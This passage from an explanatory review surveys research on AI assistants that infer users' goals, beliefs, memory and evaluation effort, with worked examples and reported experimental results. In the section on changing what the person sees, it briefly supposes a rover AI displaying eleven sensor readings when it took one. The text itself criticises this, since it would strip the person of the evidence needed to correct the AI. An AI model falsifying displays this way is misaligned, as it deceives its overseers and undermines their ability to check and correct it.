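The system initially treats all values of the weight α from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and infers α along with θ. In the ten-option example, suppose a planning user would say yes 90% of the time. If α were 0.5 and the system already knew which options were relevant, it would calculate a 0.94 probability that a yes was planned. In practice, it must also consider that the option might be relevant.

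The researchers ran 100 simulated searches, each with 100 words and 30 questions. A simulated user who planned did better than a passive one even when the system treated answers as literal, and better still when the system modelled the user as planning. Results were worst when the user was passive but the system modelled them as planning. The mixture did about as well as the correct model with both kinds of user. Planning three or four questions ahead clearly improved results further.

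Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, have a short proof that explains this ranking. It covers any game in which the person and the robot share one payoff. A literal person just does the task, and a literal robot is the best response to that person. A teaching person chooses actions to inform the literal robot. Then:

- The literal robot does at least as well with the teaching person as with the literal person, assuming that the teaching isn't counterproductive.
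- With the literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, because the literal robot is the best response.

Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than looking for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

Their example is a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teaching person always takes the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement, the probability it assigns to grass being forbidden rises to 0.67 if it assumes the person is literal, and to 1 if it assumes the person is teaching. If the person was only walking to work, a robot that assumed teaching may have ruled out the grass without good reason.

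Milli and Dragan also analysed routes that 60 real people had taken through grids of safe and dangerous tiles. Some of these people knew that another person would learn from their route. Even from these people's routes, a robot that expected teaching identified the dangerous tiles no more accurately than a literal one. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation reduces the literal robot's accuracy less. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference. The mixture model depends on a similar estimate, so it may have the same problem.

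Peltola and colleagues got encouraging results in a small proof-of-concept study with real people. Ten university students and researchers answered questions about 20 words, each of which was the target once. Each round had 15 questions, and participants completed every round with both the mixture system and the literal one, without knowing which was which. The mixture system asked about more relevant words on average, and the difference was significant at the 1% level after 12 questions.

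In the study, the mixture gave a more useful interpretation of these people's answers than the literal model did, but it is less clear that they were planning ahead. The mixture might have worked better even for someone who said yes to anything roughly related to the word, without thinking about the next question. The participants also had unusually good reasons to steer the system, because the researchers had asked them to help it find the word quickly and offered an extra cinema ticket for doing so.

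### Replying to what the AI seems to want

In the fire example, the person can watch which way the AI walks instead of guessing its level. Yu and colleagues built a model of how people interpret such movements and trained an AI to plan with that model. In their main game, a person and an AI move around an eight-by-eight grid. Each has a star and a triangle they can reach. They score if both reach the same shape within 20 moves, but not if they collide or choose different shapes.

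The model has two layers. The lower layer is a *behavioural level-0* player, who heads for a goal without considering the partner and doesn't always take the best route. To build it, the researchers told 190 people which shape to aim for, recorded their moves, and trained a neural network to imitate those moves. The network predicted 79% of the moves of people who were not in its training data, while a model that always took the shortest path predicted 45%.

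The upper layer, at level 1, is a person who assumes that the AI moves like this network and works out its goal from its moves. Their belief that the AI is heading for goal g is

B(g | moves so far) ∝ λ(g) × Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g),

where λ(g) is the belief they started with and π is the probability that a level-0 player heading for g would make each move. (Terms that are the same for every goal drop out.) Suppose a step upwards has a probability of 0.6 if the AI wants the star and 0.2 if it wants the triangle. From even odds, one step up raises the star's probability to 0.75, and two steps raise it to 0.90. If the person instead assumed perfect shortest paths, a single detour would rule a goal out.

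Here the person does the inverse modelling, and real people were bad at it. In a separate test with two possible goals, 200 people watched a player's moves and named its goal correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The new belief model matched 58% of their answers, and a version that assumed shortest paths matched 50%. Neither predicts well what a particular person will conclude from a particular set of moves.

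An AI can still use the model to choose moves that are easy to interpret. The researchers showed movements from four AI policies to 300 people. When the AI was not designed to make its goal clear, people identified the goal 55% to 60% of the time. They did better when the AI had been rewarded in training for making its goal easy to infer, and best when that training used the behavioural level-1 model.

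Yu and colleagues then trained an AI to play the game with simulated partners who infer its goal in this way. They compared it with one trained on partners who pay no attention to its goal. The average scores in simulation were:

| Simulated partner | AI that models behaviour only | AI that also models beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI's goal | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the AI's goal | 0.66 | 0.77 |

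Modelling beliefs is a disadvantage if the partner has none, as with the level-2 AI at the fire. The researchers therefore recruited 400 people, assigned each to one of five AI designs and had them play 30 games. The AI that modelled beliefs scored significantly higher than all four others, including two that had trained with varied groups of artificial partners. It also beat its rivals in a simpler game with 300 people.

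One layout shows how it may have done so. The AI that modelled beliefs moved upwards, towards its star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went for the star too. An AI trained only by playing with itself moved downwards, which was ambiguous, and 5 of its 13 partners matched its choice. In another layout, where most of the AIs waited for the person to commit, these two AIs did equally well.

These large experiments with real people provide good evidence that an AI benefits from considering how people interpret its moves. They provide less evidence about whether it can infer how a particular person decides, because the AI used the same model for everyone and never estimated anything about its current partner. The levels came from economics, but the behaviour at level 0 came from about 136,000 recorded decisions in the same game. An assistant that meets someone in a new task won't have such data.

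### Simulating how a person learns

Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes a person's behaviour is stable, although it may change as the person gets used to an AI. In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez propose an alternative to inferring goals from behaviour. Their AI runs a simulated learner alongside the person, gives it the same experiences and predicts that the person will make the same choices as the simulated learner.

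The simulation follows *instance-based learning*, a theory in which people store each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. The value of an option is an average of remembered outcomes, with more weight on memories that are recent, frequent or similar to the present situation. The weights also include some random noise. Suppose an option rescued 60 people on the last attempt and 100 people four attempts ago, in equally similar situations. With the theory's standard settings and no noise, the recent memory has a weight of 0.88 and the older one 0.12, so the person values the option at about 65 rather than the plain average of 80.

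Seow and colleagues combined this with level-k reasoning. They label the levels differently from Yu and colleagues, so their level-1 player learns from its own choices and ignores its partner. Their level-2 player uses an internal copy of the level-1 player to predict what its partner will do next.

In each of the task's 90 rounds, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. Sometimes they should go together, so that the firefighter can suppress the fire while the medic works, and sometimes they should split up. In simulations, a level-1 and a level-2 player made the best team, especially when they needed to split up.

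The level-2 AI's advantage disappeared with real people. The researchers recruited 240 participants and analysed results from 194. Participants couldn't see what their partner chose. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, teams scored 0.64 with a level-2 AI and 0.65 with a level-1 AI. They scored 0.54 with a random partner and 0.86 with an optimal one, so both AIs could have done much better. With its standard settings, the simulated learner never matched more than 65% of people's choices, so the level-2 AI prepared for the wrong choice at least a third of the time.

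When the researchers fitted five settings to each person, the match reached 80% within 15 rounds. In replays of the experiment, a level-2 AI with fitted settings did better in the rounds that required splitting up. But the model was fitted to the same choices it was then judged on, and the replays used recordings of people, which couldn't react to the improved AI. A real assistant would have to find the settings during the task.

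Nobody compared inferring goals with simulating learning in the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that inferring goals works better. Yu and colleagues had extensive data from their own game, while Seow and colleagues began with general-purpose settings. Participants also couldn't see their partner's choices, so the study tested only how well an AI predicts a person who is learning, not one who is watching the AI learn.

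### Choices that double as training data

People may also change what they do just because they know an AI will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes a split of $10, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers as unfair.

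In the first experiment, 217 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. Some knew that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon on the screen reminded them of this. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than people who had heard nothing about training. Rejecting such an offer cost them at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round.

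They may have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later, so a second experiment, with 339 recruits, included a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who weren't training an AI.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same pattern, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU, the researchers' university. When people came back to play again, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often, which suggests that doing so had become a habit.

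The planning user that Peltola and colleagues describe would choose the answers that lead to the best results later, but people don't always teach this way. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, in some cases including their own. Accepting low offers would have earned them more right away and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later, but they rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. An inverse model would misinterpret these people if it assumed careful planning or if it ignored that they were teaching.

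This matters for any assistant whose model of people comes from ordinary behaviour. Suppose that an unfair offer feels as bad to someone as losing $2. Under the noisy-rational formula with β = 1, they accept an offer of $2 half the time. If they know that an AI is learning from them, they might act as though the unfairness felt as bad as losing $3, and accept only 27% of the time. An AI that assumes they are behaving normally will estimate their distaste at $3, and may then turn down offers on their behalf that they would have been happy to take. Conversely, an AI that has correctly measured the $2 in private will predict too many acceptances once the person knows that it is learning from them.

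An AI's presence can affect people's choices even without any training. In all five games in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that led to lower payoffs when their partner was an AI than when it was a human. But the 2023 experiments found no significant difference between responses to offers from an AI and offers from people, so the effect seems to depend on the setting.

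Fitting the model to people who know that the AI is learning from them would improve its predictions in that situation, but it would not establish what they want. Someone might reject a $2 offer because of how much they mind the split or because of how they think an AI should treat everyone else. Observing them after the training ends may not resolve this, because their changed behaviour can persist.

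## When the person's beliefs are wrong or their memory fails

In the ultimatum game, both players can see the offer. In many other tasks, people act on what they believe about things they can't see, so an AI observing them has to infer their beliefs as well as their preferences. Two players who want the same thing can still disagree about what to do if they hold different beliefs about the state they are in. Çelikok and colleagues call this the *belief alignment problem*. It can arise even when the players have seen the same evidence, because they may interpret it differently.

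### A sensor that only one player trusts

Their example is RockSample, a standard test for planning programs that Smith and Simmons devised in 2004. A rover drives around a grid of squares with rocks on some of them. Only some of the rocks have scientific value, and the rover knows where the rocks are but not which ones are good. Sampling a good rock earns a reward. Sampling a bad one costs 10 points in the version that *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012) describes. The rover can check any rock from a distance, but its sensor is less reliable further away. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives the sensor's accuracy as

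(1 + η)/2, with η = 2^(−d/d₀),

where d is the distance to the rock and d₀ is the distance at which η falls to a half. On top of the rock the sensor is always right, and from very far away it is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose an AI and a person share control of the rover under the same override rules as in the car. They agree about everything except d₀. The AI has the correct value and trusts the sensor over long distances, while the person thinks the sensor is nearly useless unless the rover is close to the rock. If a rock is 10 squares away, a d₀ of 31 squares gives an accuracy of 90%, and a d₀ of 3 squares gives 55%.

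Both start with even odds that the rock is good, and the sensor reads "good". This multiplies the AI's odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, raising its probability to 0.90. It multiplies the person's odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, raising their probability only to 0.55. The person would need 11 good readings in a row to reach 0.90. They would usually need more, because the sensor is wrong one time in ten and each wrong reading cancels a right one. On average, they would need about 14 readings.

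The person's best plan is therefore to drive to every rock, check it up close and sample the good ones. The AI's best plan is to check all the rocks from the starting corner and drive only to the good ones. If the AI proposes to skip a rock after one bad reading, the person will override it.

In the example of the tempted passenger, the car compromised by taking a detour. Çelikok and colleagues point out that the obvious compromise here, driving part of the way before checking, may not work because the person distrusts any reading taken before the rover reaches the rock. In their example, the person would accept two good readings from three squares away, where they believe readings are 75% accurate, but by then the rover has already driven seven of the ten squares.

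### What it costs to convince someone

The AI can also stay where it is and keep checking until the person agrees. Suppose each reading takes one step, skipping a bad rock saves 10 steps, and the person will skip a rock once they are 90% sure it is bad. If the rock really is bad, the averages are:

| Accuracy the person assumes | Lead of bad readings over good ones they need | Average number of readings | Steps saved overall |
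|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| 70% | 3 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 60% | 6 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 55% | 11 | 13.75 | −3.75 |

If the person assumes 55%, the AI does better to drive to a rock it is almost certain is worthless than to convince them otherwise. Çelikok and colleagues identify a trade-off here. The AI can guide the person only if their beliefs are close enough, and bringing them close enough can lose more reward than the guidance gains. Taking readings of good rocks makes convincing the person even less worthwhile, because the rover has to drive to those rocks anyway.

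The person also has to allow the sensor readings. Someone who thinks the sensor is nearly useless sees each reading as a wasted step that may be worth overriding. A machine-optimistic person might still tolerate a long series of readings, because they expect each wasted step to be the last.

The example probably exaggerates how stubborn people are, because the person in this model revises their belief about the rock but never about the sensor. If the sensor were right only 55% of the time, 11 readings would all agree about once in 650 tries, so most people would start to suspect it was better than they had thought. Someone who initially gave the AI only a 10% chance of being right about the sensor would need 6 good readings in a row to reach 0.90, not 11. Çelikok and colleagues leave modelling people who learn about the sensor to future work.

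### A bound on the disagreement

They also derived a general bound on how the gap between the two beliefs changes. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the AI's belief to the person's. It is 0 when the two agree, and it grows as the person gives less probability to what the AI considers likely. After one more action and observation, the expected value of the new gap D′ satisfies

E[D′] ≤ (1 − α) × D + 3v√ε − (v × D / (√2 × log(1/μ)))².

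The other symbols have these meanings:

- **α, the minimal mixing rate,** measures how far random change makes the past irrelevant. For each pair of states, it adds up the overlap between the probabilities of what happens next, then takes the smallest total. If a restaurant tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to open, α is 1, and a disagreement about whether it was open yesterday no longer matters. If two different states never lead to the same next state, α is 0.
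- **v, the value of observation,** measures how much the observations reveal about the state. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, defined it so that it is 0 when the observations reveal nothing and 1 when they reveal everything. For one rock and a sensor with 90% accuracy, it is 0.8.
- **ε, the error in the person's sensor model,** is an upper limit on the divergence between the true chances of each reading and the chances the person expects. In the example, it is 0.29.
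- **μ** is a lower limit on the probability that either player gives to any state.

The first term is the previous gap between the beliefs, reduced by any random change in the world. The second allows for the harm when the person misinterprets a new observation, and the third is the guaranteed benefit of that observation. In RockSample, driving doesn't change which rocks are good, so α is 0 and only readings can narrow the gap. But more informative readings increase the second term as well as the third.

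After the first good reading in the example, D is 0.29. With μ at 0.1, the bound for the next reading is 0.29 + 1.30 − 0.01, or about 1.6. Another reading should actually push the two beliefs further apart, to an expected gap of 0.37, because the AI becomes confident much faster than the person. If every reading is good, the gap peaks at 0.45 after the second and falls to 0.10 by the eleventh.

The bound is consistent with this pattern but far too loose to predict it. When α is 0, it guarantees that the gap will narrow only if ε is below 1/36, about a tenth of the error in the example. The theorem also requires v to be positive, but when the grid has more than one rock, v is formally 0 for any single check because a reading of one rock reveals nothing about the others. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what helps and hurts than for deciding when to stop taking readings.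 Çelikok and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and ran no experiments on RockSample.

### Changing what the person sees

An assistant that controls the display has an easier option, which is to choose what the person sees. *Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) tested this with 12 real people. The assistant learns a model of how a person turns observations into beliefs, then shows the observation that should bring the person's belief closest to its own, using the same measure of divergence as above. Learning the model requires data on what the person was trying to do in earlier attempts, so that the assistant can infer which beliefs would have made their actions sensible.

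In one task, participants navigated a small grid using an assistant's messages about objects in front of them. The researchers had left some objects off the participants' map, so messages about those objects were no help. The assistant at first assumed participants knew where everything was. After learning from their moves, it stopped mentioning the missing objects and chose distinctive landmarks that were on the map. Participants reached their goals significantly faster than without help.

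This is direct evidence that an AI can infer a gap in real people's knowledge from their behaviour. But the gap was the same for everyone, and the assistant had to estimate only one number. One person's moves were still too noisy to learn from, so the researchers pooled data across participants, whereas a newly installed assistant would have data from only one person.

In another task, participants tried to keep a spacecraft level while landing it. The assistant learned a separate model for each person and exaggerated the tilt shown on an indicator. With this help, the spacecraft tilted less on average. Everyone played without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but performance rose sharply when the assistance began.

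The exaggerated indicator was technically false. An AI on the rover could use the same trick by taking one reading and displaying eleven. That would save time if the AI were right about the sensor, but if it were wrong, the person would lose the evidence needed to correct the AI, and anyone who discovered the trick would have good reason to trust the readings even less.

Often the person has missed something, and the AI can tell them. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates a parent who comes home to find that a party has left most household objects in the wrong places. A robot follows the parent and keeps two maps, one of where things are and one of where the parent thinks they are. Whenever the parent's position and gaze would let them see an object, the robot updates that object's location on the second map. In a test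 lasting about a minute, the second map was off by an average of 0.36 metres per object.

The robot then used a language model to decide which of the parent's mistakes mattered for a task such as cooking. With the most cautious prompt, the model mentioned only 41% of the relevant objects, though 77% of those it mentioned were relevant. The simulated parent notices everything in view and never forgets it. Kolb and colleagues note that no one has collected data on what real people know about the objects around them in a typical home or workplace.

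### A person who plans around forgetting

People also have false beliefs about things they have seen and forgotten, such as where they left their phone. Zhu and colleagues model such a person and have an AI infer how forgetful the person is while tracking what the person currently believes.

The task is a *T-maze*, a classic test of memory. A simulated person starts in a hallway with a room at the bottom that contains an object, such as a ball. At the top, the hallway splits into two arms with a different object at the end of each. The person has to reach the object that matches the one in the room. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for reaching the matching object and 0 for choosing the wrong arm.

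The person keeps a record of everything they have seen and done. At every step, each stored sighting of the object in the room has a probability θ, the *decay rate*, of turning into a default value that no longer identifies the object. With θ at 0.4, a single sighting has a 0.6⁴, or 13%, chance of lasting four steps. If the person looks on three steps in a row, so that the sightings have to last four, five and six steps, the chance that at least one survives rises to 23%.

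The person recalculates their belief from the whole record at every step, whereas the usual method for a POMDP updates the previous belief and can then discard the observations behind it. With recalculation, someone who was certain about the ball can go back to even odds without seeing anything new. The person then makes a noisy-rational choice based on the recalculated belief, as computational rationality suggests.

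Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each of 11 decay rates from 0 to 1. Typical routes looked like this:

| Decay rate θ | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| 0 | takes one step down to see the object, then goes straight to the correct arm |
| 0.4 | looks at the object repeatedly before leaving |
| 0.7 | sets off, forgets the object and goes back to check |
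| 1 | never looks, and picks an arm at random |

A quick guess is the best the last person can do, because they would retain nothing from looking. Guessing quickly might make them seem not to care about the reward.

The researchers trained each policy with its own decay rate, so these people have all adapted to their own forgetfulness. They resemble Beth, who planned her route around temptation. A forgetful person as naive as Alice might look once and set off as though their memory were perfect. An AI that expected forgetful people to take precautions would then overestimate this person's memory, at least until they hesitated at the junction.

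### Inferring the memory and the decay rate together

The AI sees what the person sees and does, but not what they remember. It has to infer their memory and θ together, because each estimate depends on the other. Going back to check suggests forgetfulness only if the person no longer remembers what they saw, and θ determines how likely they were to remember it.

An exact calculation would have to sum over every possible version of the person's memory at every step, and the number of versions grows as the record gets longer. Zhu and colleagues give the amount of computation as |S|^t × t!, where |S| is the number of states and t is the number of steps. With 40 states and only 10 steps, that is about 4 × 10²².

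They instead use *nested particle filtering*, an approximation that tracks a limited sample of possibilities. Crisan and Míguez (2013), in *Nested particle filters for online parameter estimation in discrete-time state-space Markov models*, developed it for problems that combine a fixed unknown, here θ, with a hidden state that keeps changing, here the memory. The program holds a set of candidate decay rates, each with a weight. For every candidate, it also holds a set of imagined memories with weights of their own. After each of the person's actions, it updates them as follows:

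1. Take one candidate decay rate and one of its imagined memories.
2. Add the latest observation and action to that memory, then make it forget sightings at random, at the candidate's rate.
3. Calculate what someone with this memory would believe.
4. Look up the probability that someone with this belief and decay rate would take the action the person actually took.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every memory of every candidate.
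6. Multiply each memory's weight by its probability from step 4.
7. Multiply each candidate's weight by the sum of its memories' new weights, then rescale the candidates' weights so that they add up to 1.
8. Rescale the weights of each candidate's memories in the same way.

For example, suppose there are two candidates, 0.1 and 0.7, with equal weights and ten imagined memories each. The person saw the ball one step ago and now turns back towards the room. Someone who remembers the ball would do this 5% of the time, and someone who has forgotten it, 80%.

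| Candidate θ | Memories that still include the ball | Probability of turning back | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.575 | 0.82 |

The same action also changes the weights of the memories, and the probability that the person has forgotten the ball, averaged over both candidates, rises from 0.40 to 0.91. The AI has learned something lasting about the person and something about their current belief, and it needs the latter to decide whether to help now.

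The computation needed for an update is now proportional to N × M × t × |S|, where N is the number of candidates and M is the number of memories per candidate. With 11 candidates and 100 memories each, the 10-step example comes to 440,000, which a computer can handle in real time. This method introduces some sampling error. Crisan and Míguez prove that, under certain conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√M, so quadrupling both N and M halves it.

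### How quickly the estimate settles

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on simulated people with each of the 11 decay rates, using five random seeds and 100 steps per run. The AI initially treated all 11 rates as equally likely. Its average estimate ended within 0.0087 of the true rate, whereas always guessing 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27. The error fell 90% from its level after the first step within 45 steps, and 95% within 78. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or about two or three trips through the maze.

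In a run with a true rate of 0.4, the AI treated both 0.4 and 0.6 as plausible for a while, because people with these rates often act alike. Further observations eventually favoured 0.4. The uncertainty would probably have done little harm, since an assistant would help both kinds of person in much the same way.

These results depend on how much the AI knew in advance. It knew the layout and rules of the maze, what the person wanted and the exact way memories decay. It also started with trained policies for all 11 decay rates, because training a new one during the task would take too long. A more complicated task, or a person with several limits at once, would need many more policies.

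The true rate was also always one of the candidates, so the error could fall to zero once the AI picked the right one. If a person's true rate were 0.45 and the AI settled on a single candidate, its estimate would be off by at least 0.05, nearly six times the reported average error.

The assumed pattern of forgetting also matters. In this model, a person is as likely to forget a sighting at the next step if they have remembered it for 10 steps as if it is new. Human memories that have lasted a while are usually more durable. An AI that ignored this could overestimate someone's forgetfulness from their first few lapses, then remind them of things they still remember. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users.

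In the extended version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues also varied a parameter that controls how reliably the simulated people follow their preferred actions. The method was slowest and least accurate at the highest value they tried. They say this is because higher values make people's actions more random, but in their published formula higher values make them less random. So it is unclear whether the AI had more trouble with erratic people or consistent ones.

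### A reminder or an instruction

In the final experiment, an assistant uses these estimates to help the simulated person. It knows which arm is correct, and at each step it can do one of three things:

- **Nothing**, which is free.
- **A memory hint**, which reminds the person of something they saw earlier and has a small cost.
- **An action hint**, which suggests the best next move and costs more.

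The simulated person always believes a memory hint, which restores the lost sighting to their record. They follow an action hint only when they are unsure what to do, meaning that the *entropy* of their choice probabilities is above a threshold. Entropy is higher when the options are closer to equally likely. Someone equally likely to go left or right has an entropy of 0.69, and someone 95% likely to go left has an entropy of 0.20. If the threshold were 0.5, the first person would follow the hint and the second would ignore it.

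The assistant learned through reinforcement learning which type of help to give, based on its current estimates of the person's decay rate and memory. Fixed rules then determined the content of that help. An action hint suggested the best move, while a memory hint came from a list of important sightings that the assistant had saved using criteria the researchers wrote for this task.

The assistant rarely interrupted people with memory decay rates of 0.3 or less. It gave those between 0.4 and 0.8 many more memory and action hints, with occasional memory hints near the end of a trip and just before the person had to choose an arm. For those at 0.9 or above, it relied more on action hints. At a rate of 0.9, a person has a 10% chance of still remembering a reminder at the next step, so it helps little unless they can act on it immediately. Someone with no memory got a single action hint at the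 last step of each trip.

This pattern is sensible, and an assistant that treated every mistake as random noise would have no reason to choose a reminder over an instruction. But Zhu and colleagues report which hints the assistant gave, not how much more often people reached the right object with its help. No real people took part, and the rules for how people respond to hints are assumptions. A real person might dismiss a reminder or be insulted by repeated ones.

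The experiment also leaves out false memories, the most troublesome kind of memory failure. When the simulated person forgets the ball, they become unsure, and so are willing to follow advice. Someone who wrongly remembered a different object would confidently go to the wrong arm and ignore an action hint. A memory hint would still correct them, but only because the model assumes that people always believe the AI over their own memory of what they saw.

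## Suggestions that are too hard to check

A hint such as "turn left" takes no effort to understand, so the simulated person in the maze only had to decide whether to follow it. Other suggestions take work to judge. For example, an AI assistant might offer a programmer a rewrite of a payment system that changes 40 files. The rewrite may be better, but confirming this would take a day, so the programmer turns it down. If the assistant doesn't account for the effort of checking, it will conclude that the programmer dislikes the new design. It may then never offer the design in smaller pieces, which the programmer would have accepted.

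Zhu, Katt and Kaski, who also built the model of the forgetful person, study this problem in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*. They call it *proposal-based sequential assistance*, or ProSE. The assistant repeatedly suggests a new version of something, such as a program or a plan. If the person accepts, the suggestion becomes the current version; otherwise nothing changes. The assistant's score is the value the person places on the final version. The assistant has to learn from the person's replies what they want and how hard they find it to check a suggestion.

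### Value against effort

The forward model builds on the rule in which a person with limited capacity weighs value against a default way of acting. With only two possible replies, that rule becomes

P(accept) / P(refuse) = [P₀(accept) / P₀(refuse)] × exp(β × ΔV),

where P₀ is what the person would do with little thought and ΔV is how much better the new version is for them. The researchers assume that this default leans further towards refusal the more a suggestion differs from the current version. They justify this with research on people's bias towards the status quo and on mental load. Setting the ratio in square brackets to exp(−β × ρ × g(d)) gives

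P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [ΔV − ρ × g(d)])).

- **d** is the distance between the two versions, in whatever measure the designer chooses.
- **g(d)** converts distance into effort. The main experiments use d², so a suggestion twice as far away is four times as hard to check.
- **ρ** is the person's *evaluation cost*, the extra value they require for each unit of effort.
- **β** is the sharpness of their choices, as in noisy-rational choice.

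Suppose β is 1 and ρ is 0.5. A rewrite that adds 6 in value at a distance of 4 has a penalty of 8, so the programmer accepts it with probability 0.12. If the assistant splits it into two changes that each add 3 at a distance of 2, each has a penalty of 2. The programmer accepts each change with probability 0.73 and both with probability 0.53. For a programmer who checks code easily, with a ρ of 0.1, the single rewrite is the better offer because the probability of accepting it is 0.99, compared with 0.87 for accepting both smaller changes.

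Effort has the opposite effect here from the one it had in the self-driving car, because a person who does nothing now refuses the AI's action instead of allowing it.

### Learning from a likely refusal

The person is equally likely to accept or refuse when ΔV equals ρ × g(d). The researchers call this boundary the *acceptance frontier*. To find which suggestions reveal most about ρ, they use *Fisher information*, which is high when a small change in ρ would noticeably change how the person replies. If p is the probability of acceptance, the information in one reply is

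β² × g(d)² × p × (1 − p).

In the paper's example, a suggestion at distance t adds t in value and has a penalty of 0.5t², and β is 1. The formulas give:

| Distance | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

The acceptance frontier is at distance 2, but a suggestion is most informative near distance 3, where the person will probably refuse it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski prove that information always peaks beyond the frontier if effort eventually outgrows value. At the frontier, p × (1 − p) is at its maximum, so going slightly further barely reduces it, while g(d)² is still rising. Both factors are smaller at distances below the frontier.

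For example, suppose an assistant considers a ρ of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.7 equally likely. At distance 2, a person with a ρ of 0.3 accepts 69% of the time, and a person with a ρ of 0.7 accepts 31% of the time. An acceptance therefore raises the probability of 0.3 to 0.69, and a refusal raises the probability of 0.7 by the same amount. At distance 3, the acceptance rates fall to 57% and 4%. A refusal still raises the probability of 0.7 to 0.69, but an acceptance raises the probability of 0.3 to 0.94. The researchers stress that refusals are useful evidence, but in their example about four-fifths of the expected information at distance 3 comes from the possibility of a surprising acceptance.

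The calculation also treats the value of the suggestion as known. If the assistant is unsure of this value, then when the programmer refuses the 40-file rewrite, the reason could be that they dislike the design or that they have no time to read it. Offering a small piece of the same design would help the assistant tell which.

### A planner that looks two suggestions ahead

The planner, ProSE-Plan, keeps a probability for each combination of preference, ρ and β on a fixed list. Before making a suggestion, it evaluates every candidate as follows:

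1. Calculate the chance that the person will accept, averaged over the current belief.
2. Imagine that they accept, update the belief accordingly, and find the best second suggestion from the new version.
3. Imagine that they refuse, update the belief, and find the best second suggestion from the unchanged version.
4. Average the two results, weighted by their probabilities.

This is Bayes-adaptive planning cut off after two suggestions. The researchers tested it only on simulated people, with 200 runs per condition.

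In the first task, the possible versions form a map with a shared path of two steps, followed by four branches of four steps each. The person wants to reach the end of one branch within five suggestions, and the assistant doesn't know which branch. It can suggest any point on the map. With ρ at 0.30, the person would accept a direct jump to the correct endpoint 21% of the time. They would accept a jump to the middle of that branch 67% of the time, and from there a jump to the end 94% of the time.

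| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Looks two suggestions ahead and knows the person | 0.990 |
| Looks two ahead, but ignores what the first reply would teach it | 0.765 |
| ProSE-Plan | 0.515 |
| Looks one ahead and learns the person's ρ and β | 0.215 |
| Looks one ahead and assumes a typical person | 0.200 |
| Suggests at random | 0.095 |

The planner that modelled the person as typical kept suggesting endpoints because its ρ of 0.18 implies that the person would accept the right endpoint 95% of the time. The one-step planner that learned about the person also suggested endpoints for its first four turns, so it had little time left to benefit from what it had learned.

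The second row is a problem for the paper's argument. That planner updates its belief after real replies but doesn't anticipate those updates when it plans, yet it beat ProSE-Plan by 25 percentage points. The paper's appendix reports this result and explains that real replies already teach the planner enough in this task, so anticipating them is partly redundant. That could explain why ProSE-Plan did no better, but not why it did so much worse. ProSE-Plan may have done worse because it looks only two suggestions ahead in a task that lasts five, which could lead it to aim too far too soon. Its first suggestion was four steps away, while the planner that knew the person started with one three steps away.

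The comparison also lacks a planner that looks two suggestions ahead but ignores effort, so it doesn't show how much accounting for effort contributed. When checking took less effort (ρ = 0.18), ProSE-Plan had no advantage over the better one-step planner. It also helped little when the shared path was already valuable enough.

The second task isolates the benefit of anticipating a reply. The assistant can make two suggestions to reach the person's favourite of two finished versions. The favourite is worth 5 to the person and the other is worth 4. Each version has a draft that leads to it, worth 1 if it leads to the favourite and −3 if it doesn't. According to the acceptance formula, the person accepts their favourite 95% of the time and the other finished version 88% of the time, so the assistant learns almost nothing about which they prefer. It learns much more by suggesting a draft, because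 the person accepts the right one 62% of the time and the wrong one 3% of the time.

ProSE-Plan always began with a draft and succeeded 81.5% of the time. A planner that looked equally far ahead but didn't anticipate belief updates never tried a draft and succeeded 55.5% of the time, little better than guessing. Making the wrong draft less unpleasant, so that the reply revealed less, led ProSE-Plan to stop using drafts.

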